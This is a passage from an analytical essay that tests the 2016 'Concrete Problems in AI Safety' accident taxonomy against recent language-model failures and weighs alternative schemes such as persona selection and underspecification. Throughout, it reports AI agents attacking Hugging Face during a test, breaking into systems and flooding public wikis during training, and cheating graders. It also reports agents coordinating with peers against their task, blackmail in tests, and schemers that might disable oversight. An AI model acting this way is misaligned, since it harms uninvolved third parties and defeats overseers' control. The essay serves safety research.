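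### Which root explains the attack?

The case for a wrong objective comes from training. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that elaborate cheating had become more common as the run went on. For example, agents searched for hidden files and grading code, and training reinforced this behaviour. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test. The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

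Under the test of perfect beliefs, it makes more sense to classify the cheating and the break-in separately. Had the agents known how the scorer worked, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, so the attack is a case of faulty learning. But while better information would make the robot with the wet mop safe, these agents would still have submitted flags they had not earned, and done so more efficiently. The cheating probably came from training that rewarded it, and a false belief about the scorer then led the agents to do much more than cheating required.

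Other parts of the incident fit faulty learning better. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes that the habit of communicating carried over to agents that were meant to work alone, which is a case of distribution shift. The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. A grader that checks only whether an agent completed the task gives no credit for stopping, just as right-or-wrong tests give no credit for "I don't know". The company is now using more graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

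Some of what the agents did is hard to explain as the pursuit of a score. METR reports that some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. Many of them had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but the investigators also describe a general inclination to help "peers". Of 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board before the attack, over 90% joined in, although the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

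Others refused, including one that reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated because it had no authority to harm a real company, until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Two agents that run on the same model had the same rewards in training, so the rewards can't explain why one joins and the other refuses. The text each agent had read probably explains some of the difference.

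OpenAI has stronger evidence that context matters. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. Adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100, without any change to the training reward.

The persona account predicts this pattern, since ChatGPT's system prompt describes the assistant that OpenAI intends. But OpenAI did not report the prompt's effect separately from the software's. The prompt might also work as an ordinary instruction to stay within the task, without affecting which character the model plays.

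The incident was unusually large, but similar ones have been reported. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. We can't tell from this count how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs it comes from.

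### Harm during training

The attack took place during a test, when the model was no longer learning. Similar behaviour had appeared earlier, while OpenAI was training the model. That is closer to what Amodei and colleagues meant by unsafe exploration, in which an agent does damage while learning by trial and error.

In May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note in a shared service, asking whether other agents had found a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents in training learned to use the service as a message board and to reach the internet through it. By 4 July they had used it so heavily that it stopped working.

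Another case came to light in September. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes models in training at OpenAI that had limited web access for a research task. They found that they could edit public wikis, and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there to help one another with the task. Willison wrote within hours of the first report, so the details may change. But the people who run those wikis had no part in the experiment and had to deal with its side effects.

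Amodei and colleagues suggested letting agents explore in simulations, or only in areas that the designer knows to be safe. OpenAI's isolated training computers serve the same purpose. The difficulty is that training involves so many attempts. If an agent has a probability $\varepsilon$ of finding a harmful shortcut on any one attempt, the probability that somebody finds it within $n$ attempts is

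$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$, the chance of taking the shortcut on any one attempt, is one in 10,000, a developer who watches a hundred attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it. The chance is 63% over 10,000 attempts and above 99% over 50,000. If the shortcut earns a reward, training then increases $\varepsilon$. When agents can message each other, only one needs to find the shortcut, because it can tell the others.

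Exploration alone therefore doesn't explain these cases. Even an agent that understood that a wiki belonged to other people would stop writing on it only if its objective gave those people some weight. One agent in OpenAI's training had to recreate a software package. It asked itself whether it was allowed to break into the original and copy it, and decided that it only needed to solve the task. It then broke in, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. Exploration led the agent to the shortcut, and the reward made it likely to take the shortcut again.

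### Where does goal-directed behaviour come from?

If rewards teach an agent to cheat, the persona account may apply only to chatbots. Marks and colleagues considered this possibility five months before the attack on Hugging Face. They asked how exhaustive their theory is, meaning whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's character would ever be surprised by what the system did. In one simulation, developers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. The Assistant might have had the character of a ruthless manager in that setting, or something else in the model might have been pursuing profit.

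They describe a range of views and name the most extreme after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction. On this view, the language model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so is useful. Those goals may be nothing like a person's, and the model might drop the act in an unfamiliar situation. Studying the Assistant would then give a false sense of security.

On the **operating system** view, the model is a simulator without goals, as Shanahan and colleagues described. Post-training can change the characters or add something like a content filter, but every plan the system makes still comes from a character.

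The **router** view lies between these. In this view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use, and this mechanism can serve a goal that none of the personas has. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model could learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then be trying to keep the user talking, even though no persona was. The system could deceive people in a similar way. A developer might train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, and the model might learn to answer such questions as a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user would then get a false answer from a sincere persona.

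Each view affects the roots differently. If the operating system view is right, an engineer can look for the cause of any goal-directed harm in a character. If the router view is right, the hidden goal probably resembles the reward, so a wrong objective remains the best diagnosis even when each reply sounds like a believable character. The shoggoth view is the most troublesome, because an engineer would be unable to infer the system's goal from either the reward or the character.

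Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, with no human games to imitate. But Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to dominate in language models. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing an existing model of a helpful person is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in their pretraining text. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

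### The coin toss

One experiment tests whether post-training changes only the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message stops just before the user reports the result, and the model must supply the next word.

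The user is speaking at that point, and a fair coin should land on each side half the time. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 versions of the message, pairing each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it dislikes and swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The model again gave much more probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. The base model, before post-training, typically gave each side about 50%.

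This is good evidence against the strictest form of the operating system view, which holds that a finished assistant only predicts text. We would not expect such a predictor to favour either side of the coin. Something the model learned about the Assistant in post-training also affects what it writes for other speakers.

The result is much weaker evidence for a shoggoth. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests. The Assistant's traits may instead have spread into everything the model writes, which a looser version of the operating system view allows. Or the model may have learned to tell stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't think the result helps much in deciding between these explanations. The preference was also an ordinary one for an assistant, to calculate dice probabilities rather than help poison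 a city.

One could narrow this down by giving the coin to two characters in a novel without any AI, with tasks that the characters and the Assistant would rank differently. If the coin's results matched the characters' preferences, the model would probably have learned a storytelling habit. If they matched the Assistant's preferences, leakage or preferences in the model itself would be more likely.

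### Will longer training tasks change the answer?

Marks and colleagues expect larger post-training runs to leave more room for goals that don't belong to any persona. However, they write that they did not have the impression that their theory became worse at predicting how assistants behave during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Their impression is some evidence, because they work with these models every day, but it isn't a measurement, and they proposed the theory themselves.

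Their colleague Evan Hubinger, who had collected the early examples of Sydney's threats, worries more about rewards. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He takes misaligned personas seriously, but sees the greatest danger in long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks that take many steps over a long period. Some of its objectives directly reward an agent for gaining power and resources or for avoiding being switched off. A model can't score well on such objectives without doing these things, so training would select for this behavior whatever character the model started with. He thinks each of the scenarios he describes is less than 50% likely to end in catastrophe.

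Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical argument that points the same way. They distinguish objectives based on outcomes from those based on the actions themselves, such as imitating what a person did. Predicting text is imitation, whereas a reward for passing tests depends on an outcome, so the growth of reinforcement learning has moved language models towards objectives based on outcomes.

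In their model, the designer's true preferences over outcomes $o$ are $r^*(o)$, but the agent pursues an approximation, $\hat{r}(o)$. The agent knows the environment $\rho^*$, which gives the probability of each outcome under each policy $\pi$, and it chooses

$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\, \hat{r}(o)$$

They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed $\hat{r}$ leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about $r^*$. Random or simple behaviour is safe in this model because causing a disaster takes skill. An agent with limited abilities can even be very useful while pursuing the same flawed objective.

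This is the first root in its purest form, and Marklund and colleagues say it covers any objective that current development methods produce. But the formula assumes that the agent chooses whatever maximises $\hat{r}$, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not. They had an answer that would have earned full marks, yet they spent days on work that could not improve their score, partly to help other agents. A defender of the argument can reply that this was incompetence, that a more capable agent would have understood the scorer, and that the assumption should therefore become more accurate as models improve.

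Developers could track which account is becoming more accurate by measuring how much context still affects models' behaviour. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference in 2025, which suggests that a rewarded habit can override instructions. The hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's usual prompt and software suggests that even a heavily trained model in 2026 behaved very differently when its surroundings resembled those of the intended assistant. These results come from different models and different kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't form a trend. If the same change of setting had less and less effect on successive models, that would support Hubinger's view.

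## Is a new root needed, or a different scheme?

Some failures fit the three roots badly, no matter how much rewards come to explain about a model's behaviour. One could read the 2016 scheme more generously, amend it, add a fourth root, or divide failures on another principle. The choice depends on what a list of roots should achieve.

### What a list of roots is for

A list of roots should cover every accident, but Amodei and colleagues did not claim that theirs did. They write in their introduction that accidents can also come from "other machine learning-related implementation errors", and none of their roots corresponds to this category.

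The list should also distinguish between accidents clearly enough that two engineers who know the same facts reach the same diagnosis. Some accidents have two causes, and engineers can record both with a good list. But if a root fits every accident, engineers can't use it to tell one accident from another.

Most importantly, a root should help engineers find a repair. Amodei and colleagues preferred to treat side effects as one problem, rather than leave each to the robot's designer, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job and a repair for one robot might work for another. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot could share a learned penalty for disturbing their surroundings while learning their jobs separately. By that standard, a new root is worth having if its failures share a repair that engineers would otherwise miss.

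These aims conflict to some extent, because a broader root covers more cases but usually suggests a vaguer repair.

### Reading the three roots broadly

The simplest option is to keep the three roots and interpret them broadly. The training corpus then counts as part of the objective, a prompt counts as the objective for one conversation, and any text that teaches a model something unwanted counts as poorly curated data. Under this reading, every failure from the myth about cracked knuckles to the attack on Hugging Face fits under one of the roots.

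Engineers may still disagree about where an accident belongs in the taxonomy. The code changes that Claude hid from a grader could be classified as a wrong objective or as faulty learning, depending on what one takes the objective to be. Naming the objective first, and then applying the tests only to that objective, would reduce the confusion. Two engineers who both start from the post-training reward should then agree.

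But the rule doesn't settle which objective they should start from, or make the repair any more specific. For the blackmail tests, a broad reading leads to the correct advice to use better data, but it would not have helped Anthropic understand why thousands of transcripts in which the assistant behaved well helped so little.

### Adding what the model falls back on

A small amendment would extend the category of faulty learning to cases where the model fell back on its pretraining prior. An engineer would then compare the situations covered in post-training with those that arise in use, and look at what the pretraining corpus contains about those that post-training didn't cover.

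The amendment also covers failures that have little to do with character. *Inverse Scaling* reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one group of winning tasks, the cause was a strong prior, meaning that models used memorised information instead of following the prompt's instructions. For example, an assistant, whether polite or rude, might complete a famous quotation in the usual way after a user has asked for a different last word.

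Emergent misalignment is harder to fit. GPT-4o gave decent answers to questions about dictators before researchers trained it on insecure code. If it had fallen back on its earlier training for questions that the code didn't cover, its answers would have stayed decent. Training on the code must have changed the behaviour it fell back on, and the amendment doesn't explain how.

### Adding a persona root

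A fourth root, persona selection failure, would cover emergent misalignment and much of what Sydney did. Its distinctive repair would be to change what the training examples or the prompt imply about the speaker.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the repair with a comparison to children. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. The rewarded actions may be almost the same, so someone who looked only at them would not expect the children to learn different things.

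The persona root can also help people identify a problem before any harm occurs. Marks and colleagues warn that if a developer trains an assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration, the model might infer a character who believes otherwise and is lying, perhaps under pressure. It might then portray that character as resentful of its developer. The training objective would have worked as planned, and the examples would contain no obvious error. This prediction from their theory still needs to be tested, but nobody using only the original roots would have a reason to test it.

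The persona root also has a gap, because a story can go wrong without a badly chosen character. Marks and colleagues mention the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose main character is gradually corrupted. A language model could write a story in which the Assistant is sincerely helpful at first and becomes corrupt later. An engineer who examined the Assistant's traits at the start would find nothing wrong, because it would have no hidden plan yet. The problem would lie in the kind of story the model was continuing.

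### Adding a root for behaviour that training leaves open

A wider fourth root would cover any harm that occurs because training left the model's behaviour underdetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a machine-learning pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model) underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on new examples of the kind used in training.

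Let $R(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ on such examples. For some small tolerance $\epsilon$, the near-best models form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \left\{ f : R(f) \leq \min_g R(g) + \epsilon \right\}$$

Training returns one member of this set, and the score gives no reason to prefer it to the others. D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets details like the starting weights. Ordinary test scores barely changed, but results on stress tests, which measure how a model handles particular kinds of input, differed between runs. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

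They distinguish this from a structural failure, where the best-scoring model is itself bad. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did help predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so every near-best model would use them, and retraining with another seed would not help.

This gives a test for the root. A fault passes if we can keep the objective and the data, change the rest of the training, and get an equally good model without the fault. The myth about cracked knuckles fails and stays under wrong objective, because a model that never repeats it has a higher prediction loss. The praise for dictators passes, because a model could write the same insecure code without praising dictators. Changing the seed may not be enough to find such a model. To get a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, Soligo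 and colleagues added a penalty for changing its other answers.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Some underdetermined models keep their skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal, even though they received correct feedback throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure by two conditions. In the new setting, the model must be capable of the intended task, by which the paper means that a little prompting or further training would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour there must also fit some other goal that fitted its behaviour in training.

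In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and was penalised repeatedly, although it could see the penalties. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it failed through lack of skill. It got stuck and did nothing coherent, but it lost less reward than it had by following the wrong bot.

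The same thing can happen inside a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it replied, "What's 6?" All ten examples fitted both the goal of asking about each unknown and the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The prompt's written instruction told Gopher to give the answer once it knew all the values, which fits only the first goal, but Gopher followed the pattern in the examples.

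*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why failures of skill and failures of goal need different repairs. A better model of the world will help an agent that plans badly because its current model is poor, but it may make an agent that plans well towards the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

This exposes a gap in the 2016 scheme unrelated to personas. The agent that followed the wrong bot had a correct objective, so the first root doesn't apply. Its fault arose in learning, which suggests the third root, but more accurate beliefs about the world might only have made it better at following the wrong bot. Amodei and colleagues assumed that a system with the right objective and perfect beliefs would behave correctly, but this agent shows that a system also needs to have learned the right goal.

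Persona selection is a special case of the wider root. Many models could act as the same helpful assistant on every training prompt but as different characters elsewhere. The wider root also covers the agent with the spheres and Gopher's redundant question, neither of which involves a character.

Its weakness is that finite training always leaves some behaviour unspecified. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each required behaviour and finding ways to steer training towards acceptable solutions. Shah and colleagues fixed one of their examples by making the training more varied. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help a chatbot developer choose which of countless possible conversations to test. The persona account suggests some, such as conversations with angry users, unfamiliar names or prompts that flatter the model.

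### Dividing failures on another principle

The 2016 roots classify accidents by where they arise in the process of building a system, but other schemes use different categories. In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers divided the field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (keeping it safe when conditions change) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). This division works well for organising research but is less useful for diagnosis, because monitoring might catch almost any failure, whatever caused it.

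DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety separates misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where the system doesn't know it is causing harm. This distinction puts the model that threatened Kyle in a different class from the one that helped a founder hide a payment, and the two cases need different safeguards. But it doesn't explain why a model would knowingly cause harm.

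*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways in which maximising reward can go wrong. In goal misspecification the objective is wrong, and in goal misgeneralisation the system learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Even these two categories don't cleanly separate cases. The paper notes that both can happen at once. It also classes reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward, as a kind of misgeneralisation, whereas Amodei and colleagues had classed it as a problem of a wrong objective.

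"Inverse Scaling" has the advantage of starting from language models, since it drew its four causes from the contest's 11 winning tasks. Besides the strong prior, they are unwanted imitation of bad patterns in the training text, a distractor task that the model does instead of a similar but harder one, and misleading examples in the prompt. Each is specific enough to suggest a repair. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tried one repair on Google's PaLM models by adding a single worked example to each prompt. Performance then no longer fell steadily with model size on any task the researchers tested.

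The tasks behind these categories have quickly become outdated. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave nine of them to newer models and varied how long the models reasoned. Most models did better with more reasoning. On the task for unwanted imitation, which tests a common logical fallacy, every model scored above 98%. The newer models may have seen the published tasks in training, so these scores don't prove that the four causes have gone away. But a list built from models' mistakes in a given year needs frequent revision.

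In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the behavioural selection model, a scheme that combines rewards with what a model brings to its training. Under this scheme, training selects among cognitive patterns, the parts of a model's processing that drive its choices. Patterns that lead to rewarded actions tend to survive into the finished model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, describes three kinds of pattern that would do equally well in training. A fitness-seeker seeks reward, or influence over how the finished model behaves, for its own sake. A schemer seeks that influence to pursue some other long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, such as tailoring code to the tests and flattering the user.

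All three would cheat in training whenever cheating increased the reward. After release, a schemer might disable oversight, while a kludge would probably keep using the cheats it learned in training. Closing a loophole in the scorer would weaken the kludge's habit of cheating but leave the schemer's goal intact. Since all three get the same reward, something else has to determine which one the model learns, and the pretraining prior is an obvious candidate.

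The scheme is better at predicting what a model will do next than at locating the error behind an accident. The post's author also admits that the scheme has gaps, and thinks that a model's own reflection may shape its motives more than training does and that motives may keep changing after release as AI systems communicate and learn from one another.

### Seven failures under five schemes

The table applies each option to seven failures. The last column uses a simplified form of the Redwood scheme that classifies each behaviour by whether it came mainly from the reward or from the pretraining prior. Each entry gives the diagnosis that seems most natural, though several are debatable.

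| Failure | Three roots, read broadly | Third root includes fallback | Persona root added | Underdetermination root added | Reward or prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a common myth | Wrong objective | Wrong objective | Wrong objective | Wrong objective | Prior |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Costly evaluation | Costly evaluation | Costly evaluation | Costly evaluation | Reward |
| o3's cheating on graded tasks | Wrong objective | Wrong objective | Wrong objective | Wrong objective | Reward |
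| Grok's antisemitic posts | Wrong objective (the prompt) | Wrong objective (the prompt) | Wrong objective or persona selection | Wrong objective (the prompt) | Prior, brought out by the prompt |
| Sydney's threats | Faulty learning | Faulty learning (fallback) | Persona selection | Underdetermined behaviour | Prior |
| Blackmail in tests | Faulty learning or wrong objective | Faulty learning (fallback) | Persona selection | Underdetermined behaviour | Prior |
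| Broad harm after training on insecure code | Wrong objective | Wrong objective | Persona selection | Underdetermined behaviour | Both |

The first three rows need no new root. Whichever scheme an engineer prefers, the repair for the myth is to change the text or the loss, and the repair for o3 is to fix the scorer. The prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful produced only slightly more answers that were both true and informative, which weakens the argument that a more careful character would not repeat myths.

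The schemes differ less for Grok than the table suggests. xAI removed both the line about reflecting a post's tone, which someone who blames the objective would delete, and the line about not being afraid to offend, which someone who blames the persona would delete.

The disagreement matters more for the insecure code. If the objective is at fault, the developer should remove the bad examples, which is plainly best when somebody knows where they are. Under the persona root, the developer would keep the examples and add a request that explains them, a method called inoculation. Under the underdetermination root, the developer would penalise changes to the model's other answers and then test it with many kinds of prompt. These other repairs matter when bad examples have slipped in unnoticed or when a task is useful despite a loophole in its reward. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment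 could return after inoculation, given the right cue. Only an engineer working from the underdetermination root would routinely look for such cues.

The remedy for the behaviour in the blackmail tests depends on how the failure is classified. For faulty learning, read broadly, the remedy is more examples of correct behaviour. For the fallback clause, it is changing the text that the model falls back on. For the persona root, it is examples that show the intended character's reasons, and for underdetermination, it is more varied situations. Anthropic tried all four, and all four helped. Simple examples of good behaviour helped least in the experiment that compared them with reasoned ones, which gives some support to the persona root. But adding unused tools to ordinary chats also helped, and that changed the situation without adding anything about the assistant's character.

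### Is persona selection a mechanism or a root?

An obvious objection to a persona root is that a root should be an error somebody made, such as writing a bad reward. Acting as the wrong character happens inside the model afterwards and explains how the error led to harm, so it is a mechanism.

The 2016 paper supports this distinction. Amodei and colleagues describe side effects and reward hacking as "two broad mechanisms that make it easy to produce wrong objective functions". Persona selection would likewise be a mechanism under a root rather than a root itself.

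The objection is right about the name, but the category is still needed. Developers and operators make choices that can do harm mainly through the character they suggest. For example, an operator may tell an agent that it is a "scientific programming God", or a developer may train a model on insecure code without giving any reason for it. Neither choice has to change what counts as success at the task. One can define the root as the error of giving a model text that implies the wrong speaker. Persona selection is then the mechanism that connects the error to the harm, much as reward hacking connects a reward for using bleach to bleach being poured down the drain.

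In some cases the persona is only a mechanism. On the router view, a model whose training rewarded engagement might switch between personas that are all pleasant and sincere. If an engineer corrected one, the model would soon switch to another, so the repair is to change the reward.

Telling such cases apart requires evidence about motives, which persona research seldom provides. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most current methods only catalogue what models do across a fixed set of prompts, so they can't separate two motives that produce the same behaviour there. The post recommends examining the model's internals and running experiments in which the competing motives would lead to different actions.

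### What the 2016 authors have written since

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, listed first and second on the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", have both since written about personas. Olah co-wrote the persona selection model, and Amodei discussed personas in a January 2026 essay. Neither work proposes a new list of roots, but both describe models in terms that the 2016 paper did not use.

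In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from pretraining, and that post-training is thought to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. He uses this to dispute the claim that training will inevitably produce AI systems that seek power, which he thinks wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal in a clean, calculating way. He still expects problems, but with stranger causes. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, take a moral idea to a terrible extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. A model could even seek power because of its personality rather than through calculation.

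Amodei's best example for the question of roots is Anthropic's work on reward hacking in training. Claude was told not to cheat, and Amodei says that after cheating anyway it decided it must be a "bad person". Anthropic then changed the instructions to ask Claude to cheat whenever it could, on the grounds that this would help the company understand its training environments. Amodei writes that this solved the problem, but Dubiński and colleagues report only a substantial reduction. In both accounts, most of the wider harm went away even though the loophole in the reward remained.

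Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, rejects Amodei's account of the pessimists' argument. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes his reply. Pessimists talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, Yudkowsky says, and the number of goals makes no difference. An AI might instead maximise something like

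$$2 \times \text{paperclips} + 3 \times \text{staples} + 1000 \times \text{clocks}$$

with a hundred more terms. It would have just as much reason to take control of the world's resources.

This answers only part of what Amodei wrote. He made one claim about the number of goals and another about how a model pursues them, and Yudkowsky's formula is for an AI that maximises something. The evidence on personas is relevant mostly to the second claim. For example, the agents that kept attacking Hugging Face after they had their answers were not maximising their scores.

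Thezvi does address the second claim. He agrees that today's models are best understood as psychologically complex, but he thinks this is a way of coping with limited ability. As AI becomes more capable, he expects it to act more and more like an optimal planner, as people do in a field they have mastered. He adds that an AI guided by virtues or rules could also conclude that it should gain power.

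If he is right, a persona root would describe a passing stage, and wrong objectives would matter more with each generation of models. Nobody can test this until those models exist, but the possibility is a reason to keep persona selection separate from wrong objectives in any new scheme, so that developers can see whether their relative importance is changing.

### Causes outside the model

All of these schemes place the cause of an accident in the model, its training or its prompt. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that investigators of real accidents often find the cause elsewhere. They matched three problems from the 2016 paper with real cases.

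They compare unsafe exploration to the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. In two fatal crashes, a technical safeguard existed but people did not use it. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing outside a crosswalk. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber managers had a system for checking on operators but rarely used it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 Tesla crash, the driver could have overridden the car at any time but had come to rely on it too much.

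Raji and Dobbe's example of costly evaluation is IBM's Watson, which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million trying to turn into an adviser for doctors. Privacy law prevented Watson from learning from patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators then approved a very effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some jobs may be unsuitable for machine learning, a possibility missing from a list of technical roots.

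Their objection applies to language models too. A user complained about Sydney months before its launch, OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the company missed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Better roots would not have made anyone act on these warnings. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) has since made a similar criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*.

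A defender of the 2016 scheme can answer that it was only a list of technical problems. An organisational failure can accompany any root, so it is better treated as a separate question than as another root. An investigator would then ask both what made the model behave as it did and why nobody stopped it.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident by what the designer intended. Raji and Dobbe's criticism of this is harder to set aside, because designers sometimes accept harm to other people when it suits them. A persona root relies even more on the designer's intention, since its test compares the model with an intended character. If a company deliberately gives its chatbot a clingy personality to keep lonely users talking, and the model portrays that character perfectly, the harm to those users would not count as a persona selection failure, or as an accident at all.
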